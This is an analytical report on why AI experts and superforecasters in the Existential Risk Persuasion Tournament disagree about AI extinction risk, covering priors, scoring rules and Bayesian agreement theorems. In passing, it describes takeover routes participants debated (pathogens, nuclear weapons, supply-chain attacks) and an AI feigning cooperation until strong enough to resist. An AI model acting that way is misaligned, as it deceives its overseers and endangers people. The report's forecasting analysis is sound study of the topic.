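# Forecasting Skill and Prior Beliefs in the Disagreement Between Experts and Superforecasters on AI Risk

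## What experts and superforecasters disagree about

AI experts consider a global catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence this century much more likely than superforecasters do. Superforecasters are people whom researchers selected for their top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within two years. The best-known comparison of the two groups comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The median AI expert gave a 3% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For the broader outcome of an AI-caused catastrophe, the medians were 12% and 2.13%.

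The XPT counted any fall of the world population below 5,000 as "extinction", and the death of more than 10% of all humans within five years as "catastrophe". In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the economist who led the tournament, said the definitions took about six months. Earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from mild annoyance to human extinction, which made their numbers hard to compare, whereas everyone in the XPT answered the same question.

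The eightfold gap between the two groups' estimates makes it hard to rely on either one. The superforecasters may be better at forecasting. The two groups may also have started from different beliefs, learned different habits of argument, or attracted different kinds of people. Which group to believe depends on which of these explanations are right.

### The tournament

The XPT had 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to a post Williams wrote with the institute. Hadshar, in the institute's post on the AI results, reverses the two counts, which must be a slip, since the table in the same post records 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions. *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, an online reference entry in You On AI Field Guide, also misprints two forecasts, giving 2.31% for superforecasters and 3.9% for experts where the institute's table has 2.13% and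 3%.

The superforecasters had earned that label in the Good Judgment Project, a team that Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led in a forecasting competition run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project recruited thousands of online volunteers, scored their forecasts, and each year named the top 2% superforecasters and put them on special teams. The questions were about current affairs, such as who would win a foreign election or what gold would cost.

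To find experts, the institute contacted organisations that work on existential risk, university departments and company laboratories, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people applied. Analysts reviewed their publications and work histories and offered places to those with the most expertise. Of the 80 experts who took part, 32 were AI experts, including both machine-learning researchers and people who study the risks of AI. The others worked on biological, nuclear or climate risk, or on long-run risks in general. The headline expert medians for AI come from the AI experts alone.

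Karger described four stages to Rodriguez and Harris. Participants first forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers. The organisers then formed separate teams of superforecasters and of experts from every field, and asked participants to revise their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. In the fourth, each team saw the other teams' conclusions and could revise again. Everyone forecast the existential risks, and each person also got a random subset of 45 shorter-run questions. Participants wrote down their reasons at every stage, more than five million words in all by Karger's estimate. Each team also kept a wiki with the best case for its median forecast, the case for higher and lower numbers, and the points on which its members still disagreed.

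Paying people for accurate forecasts about 2100 is difficult because they won't be alive to collect the money. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) addressed this problem shortly before the tournament, and one solution was reciprocal scoring. For questions that resolve after 2030, forecasters gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and the other superforecasters would say. The closer these predictions were to the groups' answers, the higher the score. The hope is that if all participants try to be accurate, a good prediction of their answers will usually be a good prediction of what will happen. The institute also gave prizes for good written rationales to encourage participants to share their best arguments.

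### The numbers and their spread

The table gives the medians that Hadshar reports for AI. The last two rows cover the top 20% of each group on reciprocal scoring.

| Forecasters | Catastrophe by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 | Extinction by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts (30; 29 for extinction) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
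| Superforecasters, top fifth (16) | 0.001% | 0.46% | 1.82% | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
| AI experts, top fifth (5) | 0.03% | 0.5% | 3% | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |

The experts' median forecast for extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about 37 times for 2050 and about 8 times for 2100. While the ratio shrinks, the gap in percentage points widens for later dates. The 2030 ratio probably deserves little weight, since it compares one chance in five thousand with one in a million, and Karger himself said that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of such improbable events.

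Forecasts also vary widely within each group, so knowing a person's group helps predict their forecast, but less than the gap between the medians suggests. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3%, but the median among the five top-scoring AI experts was 0.24%. At least three of the 29 AI experts therefore gave 0.24% or less, which is below the superforecaster median of 0.38%. At least eight superforecasters gave 0.088% or less. The AI expert median is about twelve times the median of the top-scoring AI experts, but about eight times the superforecaster median.

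The people in the bottom rows may not be the best forecasters on each side. Hadshar notes that higher reciprocal scores went with lower risk estimates in both groups, and that some evidence links such scores to short-range accuracy. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters well; the two groups were about equal at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community who have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, and that alone could produce the advantage. People also tend to guess that others think roughly as they do, so an expert with a low estimate would guess the superforecasters' low estimates correctly without any special insight into AI, and would land in the top fifth for that reason.

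Small samples also matter here. After the tournament, 78 superforecasters and a little over 20 AI experts answered a further survey. Their median tournament forecasts for extinction by 2100 were 0.225% for the superforecasters and 2% for the experts, compared with 0.38% and 3% for the full groups. The medians differ only because some people didn't answer the further survey, since the forecasts themselves are the same.

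Williams reports forecasts of the year in which humans will die out. The superforecasters' median was the year 15,000, with a 90% interval from 2250 to 1,640,000. The experts' median was 6261, with an interval from 2080 to 4,750,000. These intervals appear to describe how unsure a typical forecaster was, not how far forecasters differed from one another. Precise figures such as 0.38% therefore come from people whose uncertainty on related questions spanned orders of magnitude.

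### Where the two groups part company

Experts and superforecasters disagree somewhat about how soon powerful AI will arrive. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that AI experts expected an advanced AI system, defined in the question by a long list of capabilities, in 2046, and superforecasters expected it in 2060. The experts expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters by 2050. These are real differences, but on these questions both groups expected AI to become very capable well within the century.

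They differed much more about what such capability would do to the world. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. The ratio between the groups is about ten, close to the ratio for extinction, even though this question isn't about danger. Karger took this as a clue to why they disagreed, because superforecasters seemed to expect society to absorb new capabilities gradually and under regulation, while the experts gave more weight to the possibility of a sudden break.

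The survey after the tournament gives a rough idea of how much of the disagreement comes from different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive. Participants estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence exists by 2070, meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or that transforms society as deeply. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%, so the ratio between them fell from about nine to six. When participants instead assumed a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%, the medians were 1% and 3%. Much of the gap therefore remains even when both sides assume the technology exists. The comparison is loose, since the survey didn't define extinction or specify that AI had to be the cause.

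In the team summaries of written rationales that Hadshar collects, participants disagreed about whether recent progress would continue or would need new breakthroughs, and about how an AI system could kill everyone. Doubters said that the logistics would be extremely hard, that reaching people in remote places would take a lot of effort for little gain, and that humans would fight back. Others answered that an AI could use engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons or attacks on supply chains, and that it might only need to succeed once. Some participants expected people to keep AI away from critical systems because the danger would be obvious, while others expected people to hand over control because doing so would be so much more efficient.

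The two groups disagreed less about how to allocate resources than about how likely the risks were. The institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, and both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear risk first only when they were asked, after the tournament, to divide $50 billion in a world with no existing spending. Someone can think AI is unlikely to cause extinction and still think too few people are working to prevent it.

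The forecasts made in the tournament, rather than in the later survey, date from October 2022 at the latest, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They are a poor guide to what the same people would say now.

### Four months without convergence

According to *The Extinction Tournament*, an outside account by Astral Codex Ten, the tournament was meant to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' predictive skill to produce good shared estimates. The two groups did not reach such estimates, and *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither materially changed the other's views, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share good arguments.

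They think this would be puzzling if the participants had reasoned carefully from the same clues about a distant future. It would be less puzzling if people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely the longer it would be before they could be embarrassed by a correction. In support, they point out that strong believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how high others' long-run forecasts would be.

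The first of these observations is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. An unbiased person who expects AI to become dangerous around 2050 would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. The second is harder to explain without bias, since the participants had months to learn what others thought. But it shows only that the believers misjudged other people, which they could have done whether or not they were right about AI.

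A simpler explanation is that participants did not discuss AI in enough depth. Scott Alexander, who writes *Astral Codex Ten*, suggested that many of them had barely encountered the arguments about extinction from AI before, and that a couple of months discussing those arguments alongside a dozen other questions was not enough to absorb them. In a 2023 follow-up, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had 22 people spend eight weeks on AI alone, and the two sides again changed their views little.

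### Probability, evidence and scores

Odds help explain what might lie behind this gap, because they make the effect of evidence much easier to follow than probabilities do. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 3% is therefore odds of 3 to 97, or roughly 1 to 32, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is roughly 1 to 262. For small probabilities, the two numbers are nearly equal.

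A prior is the probability a person holds before considering a particular piece of evidence. For example, if someone thinks that one in ten drugs of a certain kind works, their prior that a new drug of that kind works is 10% before they read anything about it. The probability they hold after reading about the drug is then their prior for the next piece of evidence.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence bears on a hypothesis. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. If a test comes back positive for 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy people, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 9.

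Bayes' rule combines the two. In odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 99 (a probability of 1%) and the evidence is five times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The new odds are 5 to 99, a probability of about 4.8%. With several pieces of evidence, one multiplies the odds by each ratio in turn, and each ratio must account for the evidence already counted.

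In the XPT, the median AI expert's odds of extinction were about 8.1 times the median superforecaster's, and the odds of catastrophe were about 6.3 times as high. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about eight would therefore move the median superforecaster's estimate of extinction from 0.38% to the experts' 3%. That is strong but not extraordinary evidence, slightly weaker than the medical test above. Bayes' rule also shows why discussion can fail to bring people together. Two people who accept the same fact but disagree about how probable it would be if AI were safe have different likelihood ratios for it, so their estimates can move apart even if both follow the rule perfectly.

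One measure of forecasting skill is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of fifty events, about ten should occur. Calibration alone is not enough to show skill, because a person who gives the long-run average for every question can be well calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

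The Good Judgment Project graded each forecast with the original Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question adds the squared error on "yes" to the squared error on "no". If a forecaster says 80% and the event happens, both errors are 0.2 and the score is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. A perfect forecast scores 0, a 50% forecast always scores 0.5, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 2. This scoring rule rewards honesty because, if a person believes the probability is q but reports p, their expected score is 2q(1 − p)² + 2(1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q.

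The logarithmic score, also honest in this sense, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Higher scores are better. An 80% forecast of an event that occurs scores −0.22, a 1% forecast scores −4.6, and a 0% forecast scores minus infinity.

The Brier and logarithmic scores treat forecasts of rare disasters differently. The experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and the superforecasters put it at 2.13%. If no catastrophe happens, the superforecaster's Brier score is about 0.001 and the expert's 0.029, a difference that one badly judged election would outweigh. If one does happen, the scores are 1.92 and 1.55, both very poor. The logarithmic score separates the two forecasters more sharply in that case, at −3.85 and −2.12, because it depends on the ratio between their probabilities. Nobody could score the forecasts after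 an extinction, and even a good score on a single question that resolves in 2100 would be little evidence of anyone's skill.

### Five candidate causes

Aptitude is a stable ability to forecast accurately that carries over to new questions. There is strong evidence that superforecasters have it on the kinds of questions they are usually tested on. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) reports that crowds of elite forecasters had a large and robust advantage over less accurate crowds three times their size. Identifying the elite forecasters took thousands of participants and hundreds of questions over several years. If aptitude explains the disagreement about AI risk, that is a reason to favor the superforecasters' view, and a stronger one the more their skill carries over to this subject. It is uncertain how much it does. Similar testing isn't possible for questions about the end of the century,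 and the two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 nearer-term questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

If the groups differ only in their priors, a superforecaster who starts at odds eight times lower than an expert's, and responds to every piece of evidence as the expert does, ends at odds eight times lower. Neither has made a mistake in updating, so skill at updating would not settle who is right. The reader would have to judge which starting point is more reasonable, for example by asking how often new technologies have destroyed civilisations or what usually happens to a species when a more capable one arrives. Further evidence could still help, but only if it is strong enough to outweigh an eightfold difference or bears on the starting points. The difference in priors need not come from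 general pessimism among the experts, since the two groups nearly agreed on the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids.

Professional training includes a field's education, its working habits and the kinds of argument it accepts. Machine-learning researchers spend years watching systems improve along fairly regular curves, and may find it natural to extend those curves. People who work on AI risk may be used to arguments with several theoretical steps and no historical precedent. If training produces the gap between experts and superforecasters, the experts may understand something that others lack the background to see, or they may be repeating the conventions of their profession. It would then help to know how well such arguments have held up before, in AI and elsewhere, and thirty experts with the same training may not amount to thirty independent opinions.

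Forecasting training teaches people to start from a base rate (how often similar things have happened), adjust it cautiously, and average several estimates. Superforecasters have plenty of practice in these methods, so training is easy to confuse with aptitude, but anyone can be taught them. If the gap comes from training, we would expect AI experts who took the same course to lower their estimates. Whether they would be right to do so depends on whether the method suits the question. Starting from base rates works well when there are past cases to count. For an event that has never happened, the forecaster first has to choose what counts as similar, and a class of "new technologies" gives a very different answer from a class of "new dominant species".

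The experts and superforecasters in the XPT may have been selected for different beliefs about AI before anyone made a forecast. People who think AI might kill everybody have more reason to work on AI risk than people who find the idea silly, so concern about AI could be the cause of the experts' expertise, at least for those who study risk. The tournament's intake survey is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. In the previous year, 44% of the experts, across all fields, had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

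Superforecasters were also selected, in their case by the Good Judgment Project for accuracy on questions about the next year or two, where predicting dramatic change is often wrong. This may have favoured people inclined to expect continuity as well as people who are good at judging evidence. Selection makes the number of people who agree weaker evidence on both sides. If only people who already agreed joined a field, thirty experts who agree are little more evidence than one. But selection does not make a belief false. If people studied the arguments with an open mind, became convinced and then changed career, their presence in the field is some evidence that the arguments are good. The XPT did not record what its experts believed before they entered the field.

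## Why a forecast does not reveal the prior behind it

In odds form, a forecast is a prior multiplied by the strength of the evidence, and a tournament records only the product. Nobody can tell from the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% whether the two groups started from different beliefs or read the evidence differently. More participants would make the two medians more precise but would not solve this problem, which statisticians call a problem of identification.

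### Different histories, same forecasts

The odds implied by the two forecasts differ by a factor of about 8.1. Each row of the table gives a history that ends at exactly these forecasts. The histories use illustrative numbers that nobody has measured.

| History | Superforecaster's prior | Superforecaster's likelihood ratio | Expert's prior | Expert's likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prior, different reading of the evidence | 0.1% | 3.8 | 0.1% | 30.9 |
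| Different priors, same reading of the evidence | 0.038% | 10 | 0.31% | 10 |
| Superforecaster starts higher | 0.5% | 0.76 | 0.1% | 30.9 |

A prior of 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999. Multiplying by 3.8 gives 3.8 to 999, or 0.38%, and multiplying by 30.9 gives 30.9 to 999, or 3%. If both people instead think the evidence is ten times as probable in a world where AI causes extinction as in one where it doesn't, they must have started at 0.038% and 0.31%. In the last row, the superforecaster started with the higher estimate and found the evidence mildly reassuring, so the forecasts don't even reveal who was more worried at the start.

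Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum:

log of final odds = log of prior odds + log of likelihood ratio

Each forecast gives one equation with two unknowns, the prior and the likelihood ratio. The natural logarithm of 8.1 is 2.09, so the difference in log priors and the difference in log likelihood ratios must add up to 2.09, but any split between them is consistent with the forecasts.

To tell whether people's forecasts differ because of their priors or because of how they read the evidence, researchers need another number besides each person's forecast. They could ask how probable the evidence would be if AI were going to cause extinction, and how probable it would be if AI were not. Or they could show everyone the same new evidence and record each person's odds before and after. Dividing the later odds by the earlier ones gives the likelihood ratio that person used. If experts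 and superforecasters differ only in their priors, both groups should multiply their odds by the same factor. If they read evidence differently, the experts' factor should be larger for evidence of danger.

The comparison has to use odds. Suppose a new finding doubles everyone's odds of extinction. The superforecaster goes from 0.38% to 0.76% and the expert from 3% to 5.8%. The expert's forecast rises more than seven times as much in percentage points, although both changed their odds by the same factor.

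Such a test would still measure only how people respond to the new finding. An expert might respond to it just as a superforecaster does, but still have given too much weight to an argument they read ten years ago. People also don't have a single prior about AI. A forecast from October 2022 is the result of all the evidence up to then, and also the prior for whatever came next. So the claim that the groups have different priors is incomplete unless it specifies which evidence comes after the prior.

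The wording of the question can also change the estimate. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed to a survey of the public in which asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute replied that the effect was probably weaker in the tournament, since most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. That seems right, but even a tenfold effect would exceed the whole gap between experts and superforecasters if it applied to only one group.

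### What the year 2100 could tell us

If humanity survives to 2100, the superforecaster will have given that outcome a probability of 99.62%, and the expert 97%. Survival would therefore favour the superforecaster's forecast by 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03 to 1. Someone who had thought the two forecasts equally credible would then give the superforecaster's a credence of 50.7%. Reaching 20 to 1 would take about 112 independent outcomes like this, and there will be only one. Extinction would favour the expert's forecast by about 8 to 1, but nobody would be alive to score it.

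Forecasts of catastrophe are a little easier to compare because the probabilities are larger and there would be survivors to check them. But it would still take about 28 independent non-events to favour the superforecasters' 2.13% over the experts' 12% by 20 to 1. Ordinary questions can provide much more evidence. If one person gives an event a 20% chance, another gives it 10%, and it happens, the result favours the first person by 2 to 1, which is as much evidence as 26 survivals would provide on the extinction question.

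No outcome could show why the forecasts differ. Every row of the table ends with the same two forecasts, 0.38% and 3%, so any outcome in 2100 will fit all the rows equally well.

### When people with the same prior must agree

The experts and superforecasters still disagreed after talking for four months, but this does not by itself show that their priors differ. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. Common knowledge requires more than hearing each other's forecasts. Both people must know the probabilities, each must know that the other knows them, each must know that the other knows that they know them, and so on without end.

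The proof averages each person's probability for the event over all the private information that person might have, given what is common knowledge between the two. The first person's probability is itself common knowledge, so it is the same number in every case, and her average equals that number. The same is true of the second person. Both averages are the probability of the event given the same common knowledge and the same prior, so the two people's probabilities must be equal.

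Two people with the same prior can know each other's forecasts and still disagree. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states, which we can think of as balls numbered 1 to 4. One ball is drawn, and Anna and Ben want the probability that it is 1 or 4. Anna learns only whether the number is in the lower or upper half, and Ben learns only whether it is 4. The ball is 1, so Anna says one half and Ben says one third. Each could have worked out the other's answer beforehand. They will agree if they keep exchanging forecasts. If the ball had been 3, Anna would have learned from Ben's answer that it wasn't 4, and she would have dropped to zero. When she repeats "one half", Ben can rule out ball 3, and he moves to one half as well.

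In another of his examples, two people start by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. One tosses it once and gets heads, and the other tosses it four times and gets three heads. Both should put the chance of heads on the next toss at two thirds. A listener who hears only "two thirds" can't tell how much evidence is behind the answer, and so doesn't know how much weight to give it. According to the theorem, the two people will still reach agreement if they keep exchanging updated probabilities, but they need many rounds of honest answers and careful inference.

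The XPT did not meet these conditions. People saw one another's forecasts, but Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-run forecasts. If they were wrong about what others thought, the forecasts were not common knowledge. The exchange was also slow, according to one participant who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. They recalled that feedback usually took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. They also said they knew most of their teammates only by anonymous usernames.

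Aumann's theorem also requires people to trust what others tell them, and he noted that people who respect each other may still suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning. Experts will learn little from a low forecast if they think superforecasters dismiss anything unprecedented. Superforecasters who think the experts have talked themselves into a panic will likewise learn little from a high one. The lack of convergence could therefore come from different priors, poor communication, mistrust, or faulty updating, and the theorem is not enough to determine which.

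Aumann left open whether rational people must share a prior. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that rational people should differ only because they have different information. Aumann thought his own result might count against this view, since people who respect each other do disagree heartily, but he did not consider the evidence conclusive. He remarked that reconciling people's probabilities makes sense if they are implicitly exchanging information, but not if their priors differ innately. Groups in a persuasion tournament could therefore share every argument they have and still disagree if their priors differ.

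### Disputes about where priors come from

In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, Hanson (2006) argues that it is harder than it seems for two people to rationally keep different priors once they have thought about how they came to have them. He imagines that each person has a "pre-prior", the beliefs they hold before knowing which prior they will get. His condition of "pre-rationality" requires that updating this pre-prior on which priors everyone received gives the person's actual prior.

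Suppose two astronomers have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite, and attribute this to their different priors. If their priors have to be consistent with their beliefs about where those priors came from, and either astronomer thinks nature was equally likely to have swapped their priors, whatever the size of the universe, then their priors must be the same. To keep a different prior, each has to believe that their own prior would have favoured a finite universe only in situations where a finite universe really was more likely, and that the other's prior carries no further information. Ordinary genetic inheritance gives them no reason to believe this. If a brother inherits a gene for optimism and his sister doesn't, that isn't because optimism is more justified in his case.

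We can apply the same test to careers. An AI expert might say, "If I had gone into political forecasting, I would have started with a much lower estimate, whether or not AI is dangerous." On Hanson's view, this expert should not keep the higher prior. The same applies to a superforecaster who says the reverse about their lower prior.

Each side can try to argue from how its members were selected and trained that its priors are better connected to the truth. Superforecasters can point out that the Good Judgment Project kept people whose forecasts came true, so if priors helped them succeed, the project favoured good priors. AI experts can reply that the project tested beliefs about elections and prices. The experts can't defend their priors by saying they know more about AI, because Hanson counts what a person has learned as information, not as part of the prior.

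Hanson does not prove that all rational people share a prior. Pre-priors may differ too, and people who disagree enough about where their priors came from can satisfy Hanson's condition and still disagree about everything else. It is also unclear why beliefs that nobody ever held should constrain anyone. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a post about the paper, calls the argument "not clearly right" but worth careful consideration. Even if the argument is correct, it concerns what rational people should believe, so it would not show what the 89 superforecasters and 80 experts did believe.

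### How much shared evidence brings people together

Even if people start with different priors, enough evidence should eventually outweigh them. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a version of this in 1962, and *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* (Parmigiani, 2012) reprints their statement. It applies to two people who see the same sequence of observations and update by Bayes' rule. If they agree on which events have any chance of happening, even if they disagree about how likely those events are, then both are certain that after some finite number of observations their forecasts of everything still to come will become close and stay close.

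*The Role of Absolute Continuity in “Merging of Opinions” and “Rational Learning”* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) stresses the condition that people agree about what is possible. In the XPT, neither group's median forecast for extinction is zero, so the medians pass the simplest check of this condition. But the condition covers every possible sequence of observations, which is far more demanding than agreeing that extinction could happen.

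The theorem sets no limit on how much evidence agreement requires, and it can take a lot. Suppose the superforecaster at 0.38% and the expert at 3% both see evidence of danger with a likelihood ratio of 10. They move to 3.7% and 23.6%, so the gap grows from less than 3 percentage points to about 20. An observer would see them move further apart even though they accept the same facts and update in the same way. With much stronger evidence, at a combined likelihood ratio of 10,000, they reach 97.4% and 99.7%. They now agree in practice, although their odds still differ by a factor of 8.1.

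Blackwell and Dubins cautioned that people's forecasts converge when they observe the same events, not when the date they are forecasting is further away. For example, a coin may land heads either 90% or 10% of the time. One person gives a 20% chance that the coin favours heads, and another gives 60%, so their probabilities of heads on the next toss are 26% and 58%. After watching a hundred tosses, they will almost certainly agree about the next one. But if they are asked today about the thousandth toss, they will still say 26% and 58%. XPT participants were in a similar position when they forecast 2100, because they had not seen the decades in between.

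The assumption of shared observations is also doubtful. Machine-learning researchers see experiments and failures that most superforecasters never hear about, and superforecasters follow a lot of politics that the researchers ignore. The two groups may also expect the same observations but interpret them differently. One person may take ten years of cooperative behaviour by AI systems as evidence that they are safe, while another may think that a dangerous system would also cooperate until it had enough power to stop. Both expected the cooperation, so seeing it does little to settle their disagreement.

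### Opposite conclusions from the same facts

People sometimes respond to the same evidence by changing their beliefs in opposite directions. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that this can happen even when both people are reasonable. The result is stronger than the observation that people with different likelihood ratios can move apart. It assumes that both people agree about how everything in the situation is connected, including how probable the evidence would be under every combination of circumstances. They differ only in their prior beliefs about those circumstances.

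If the evidence depends only on the hypothesis, rational people who differ only in their priors must move in the same direction when they see the same evidence. One may start at 5% and the other at 60%, but they agree on whether the evidence favours the hypothesis. In this simple setting, we therefore shouldn't expect the same new evidence to bring the experts down and the superforecasters up to a compromise at 1%. They would need to learn different things, for example by telling each other what they already knew.

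The same evidence can move two people in opposite directions when another belief affects what they take it to mean. Jern and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study suggesting that it deters crime and another suggesting that it doesn't. Both sides became more convinced of their own view. In one possible explanation, Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that the death penalty deters crime, and Bob thinks there is a 20% chance. Each also thinks there is an 80% chance that the consensus among researchers is against their own view. They agree that researchers usually find the truth when the consensus is right, but do no better than a coin flip when it is wrong, because they tend to find what they expect.

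Under the probabilities that Jern and colleagues assign, Alice's belief rises from 80% to about 88% after she reads the two studies, while Bob's falls from 20% to about 12%. Each had a reason to attribute the study that went against their view to bias. Superforecasters could similarly discount research on AI risk if they suspect that worried people dominate the field, and experts could discount outsiders' skepticism if they think outsiders dismiss strange ideas by reflex.

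Jern and colleagues also discuss an experiment in which people read about a real nuclear plant breakdown that staff had safely contained. Supporters of nuclear power became more confident that it was safe, and opponents became more confident that it was dangerous. Supporters may have thought that breakdowns are inevitable and that a safe plant contains them, while opponents may have thought that a safe plant would not break down. If an AI system misbehaves in a test and gets caught, people could interpret that in the same two ways.

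Jern and colleagues claim only that the published results can't rule out that people in these experiments reasoned this way, not that they did. Opposite movement was also uncommon in their simulations. When they drew the probabilities at random for three kinds of situation in which it can occur, the two people moved apart in 4.8% to 11.7% of trials.

Dorst's *Rational Polarization* identifies a limit on such explanations. New evidence can strengthen a standard Bayesian's belief, but the Bayesian cannot expect this in advance. If an expert who forecasts 3% is sure that a debate will raise their forecast to 5%, they should forecast 5% already. A model like that of Jern and colleagues can therefore explain why two people's beliefs diverged on one occasion, but not why people's beliefs would keep moving in a direction they could have predicted. In the XPT, most people hardly changed their forecasts.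 That would be reasonable for those who had already taken the arguments into account, but less so for those hearing them for the first time.

### What a comparison of groups mixes together

Priors and likelihood ratios describe how a person arrived at a forecast, while aptitude, training and selection explain why the person had that prior or read the evidence that way. For example, a course on base rates might lower someone's prior, and a career in machine learning might change how much weight they give to a new result. So even if the gap comes from priors, training or selection could still be its source.

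Superforecasters differ from AI experts in their record of accuracy, practice with base rates, knowledge of AI, and reasons for being in the group. Suppose the only differences were that superforecasters have forecasting training and AI experts were worried about AI before they became experts. Training might divide the odds a person gives by 8.1 while early worry has no effect, or early worry might multiply those odds by 8.1 while training has no effect. Either would produce the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%. To tell them apart, we would need forecasts from people who were worried early on and later had the training. Those forecasts should be 0.38% if training explains the gap, and 3% if early worry does.

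Very few people in the XPT fit such combinations. Only about eight superforecasters had been to an effective altruism meetup, and they had chosen to go. The later collaboration between people who disagreed about AI risk had the same problem. Rosenberg and colleagues report that all the concerned participants were domain experts and that the sceptics were mainly superforecasters. The organisers chose them because they disagreed, so the difference between the groups is partly due to recruitment.

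Selection also continued after recruitment. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The commenter guessed that joining a forecasting tournament was a stranger decision for an expert, so the experts who joined and stayed may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. The commenter suggested giving all participants a personality test and adding a third group of academics who work on unrelated subjects. Whether or not the guess is right, the median forecasts alone cannot distinguish the effect of high openness from that of expert knowledge.

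Larger surveys of experts have the same problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts for repeated estimates. It warns that these participants specialize in AI risk but have no record of accurate forecasts, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts. A high estimate could reflect the experts' knowledge, their calibration, or their reasons for volunteering.

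The experts and superforecasters had similar overall accuracy on the Forecasting Research Institute's near-term questions that have resolved. This may be because the two groups have equal aptitude, or because the superforecasters' better judgment offset the experts' greater knowledge, and average scores aren't enough to tell which.

### Whether a good prior is part of skill

Forecasting skill can itself explain a difference in priors, though this report has so far treated the two as separate explanations. Much of a forecaster's work is choosing which base rate to start from, and someone skilled at this will have better priors as a result.

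The choice can easily produce a gap as large as the one in the XPT. If we treat every possible rate as equally likely, as in Aumann's coin example, an event that has never happened in n comparable cases has a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next one. A person who counts about 320 earlier technologies, none of which wiped out humanity, gets a prior of 0.31%. A person who divides the same history more finely, into about 2,600 technologies, gets 0.038%. These are the two priors in the table's second row.

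Forecasting skill and priors are still worth distinguishing, because skill has to carry over from one question to another, whereas a prior concerns a particular question. Someone who always expects continuity may do well on two-year questions without any skill at choosing comparisons, and we could not infer from that record whether the same expectation suits the rest of the century.

The word "prior" also has two meanings. In the theorems of Aumann and Hanson, a prior is what a person believes before receiving any information, which nobody can measure. When forecasters talk about their prior, they usually mean a base rate, which they have already inferred from history. People can defend, criticise and improve a base rate, so if the experts and superforecasters differ mainly in their base rates, they can still argue about who chose better, and skill may be part of the answer. Before showing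 forecasters any evidence, a researcher could ask what comparison they chose and what estimate they start from, then check on questions that resolve whether those with good records start closer to the truth. If they do, skill and priors overlap, and the disagreement can't be divided cleanly into a part due to each.

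## What scored forecasts show about skill

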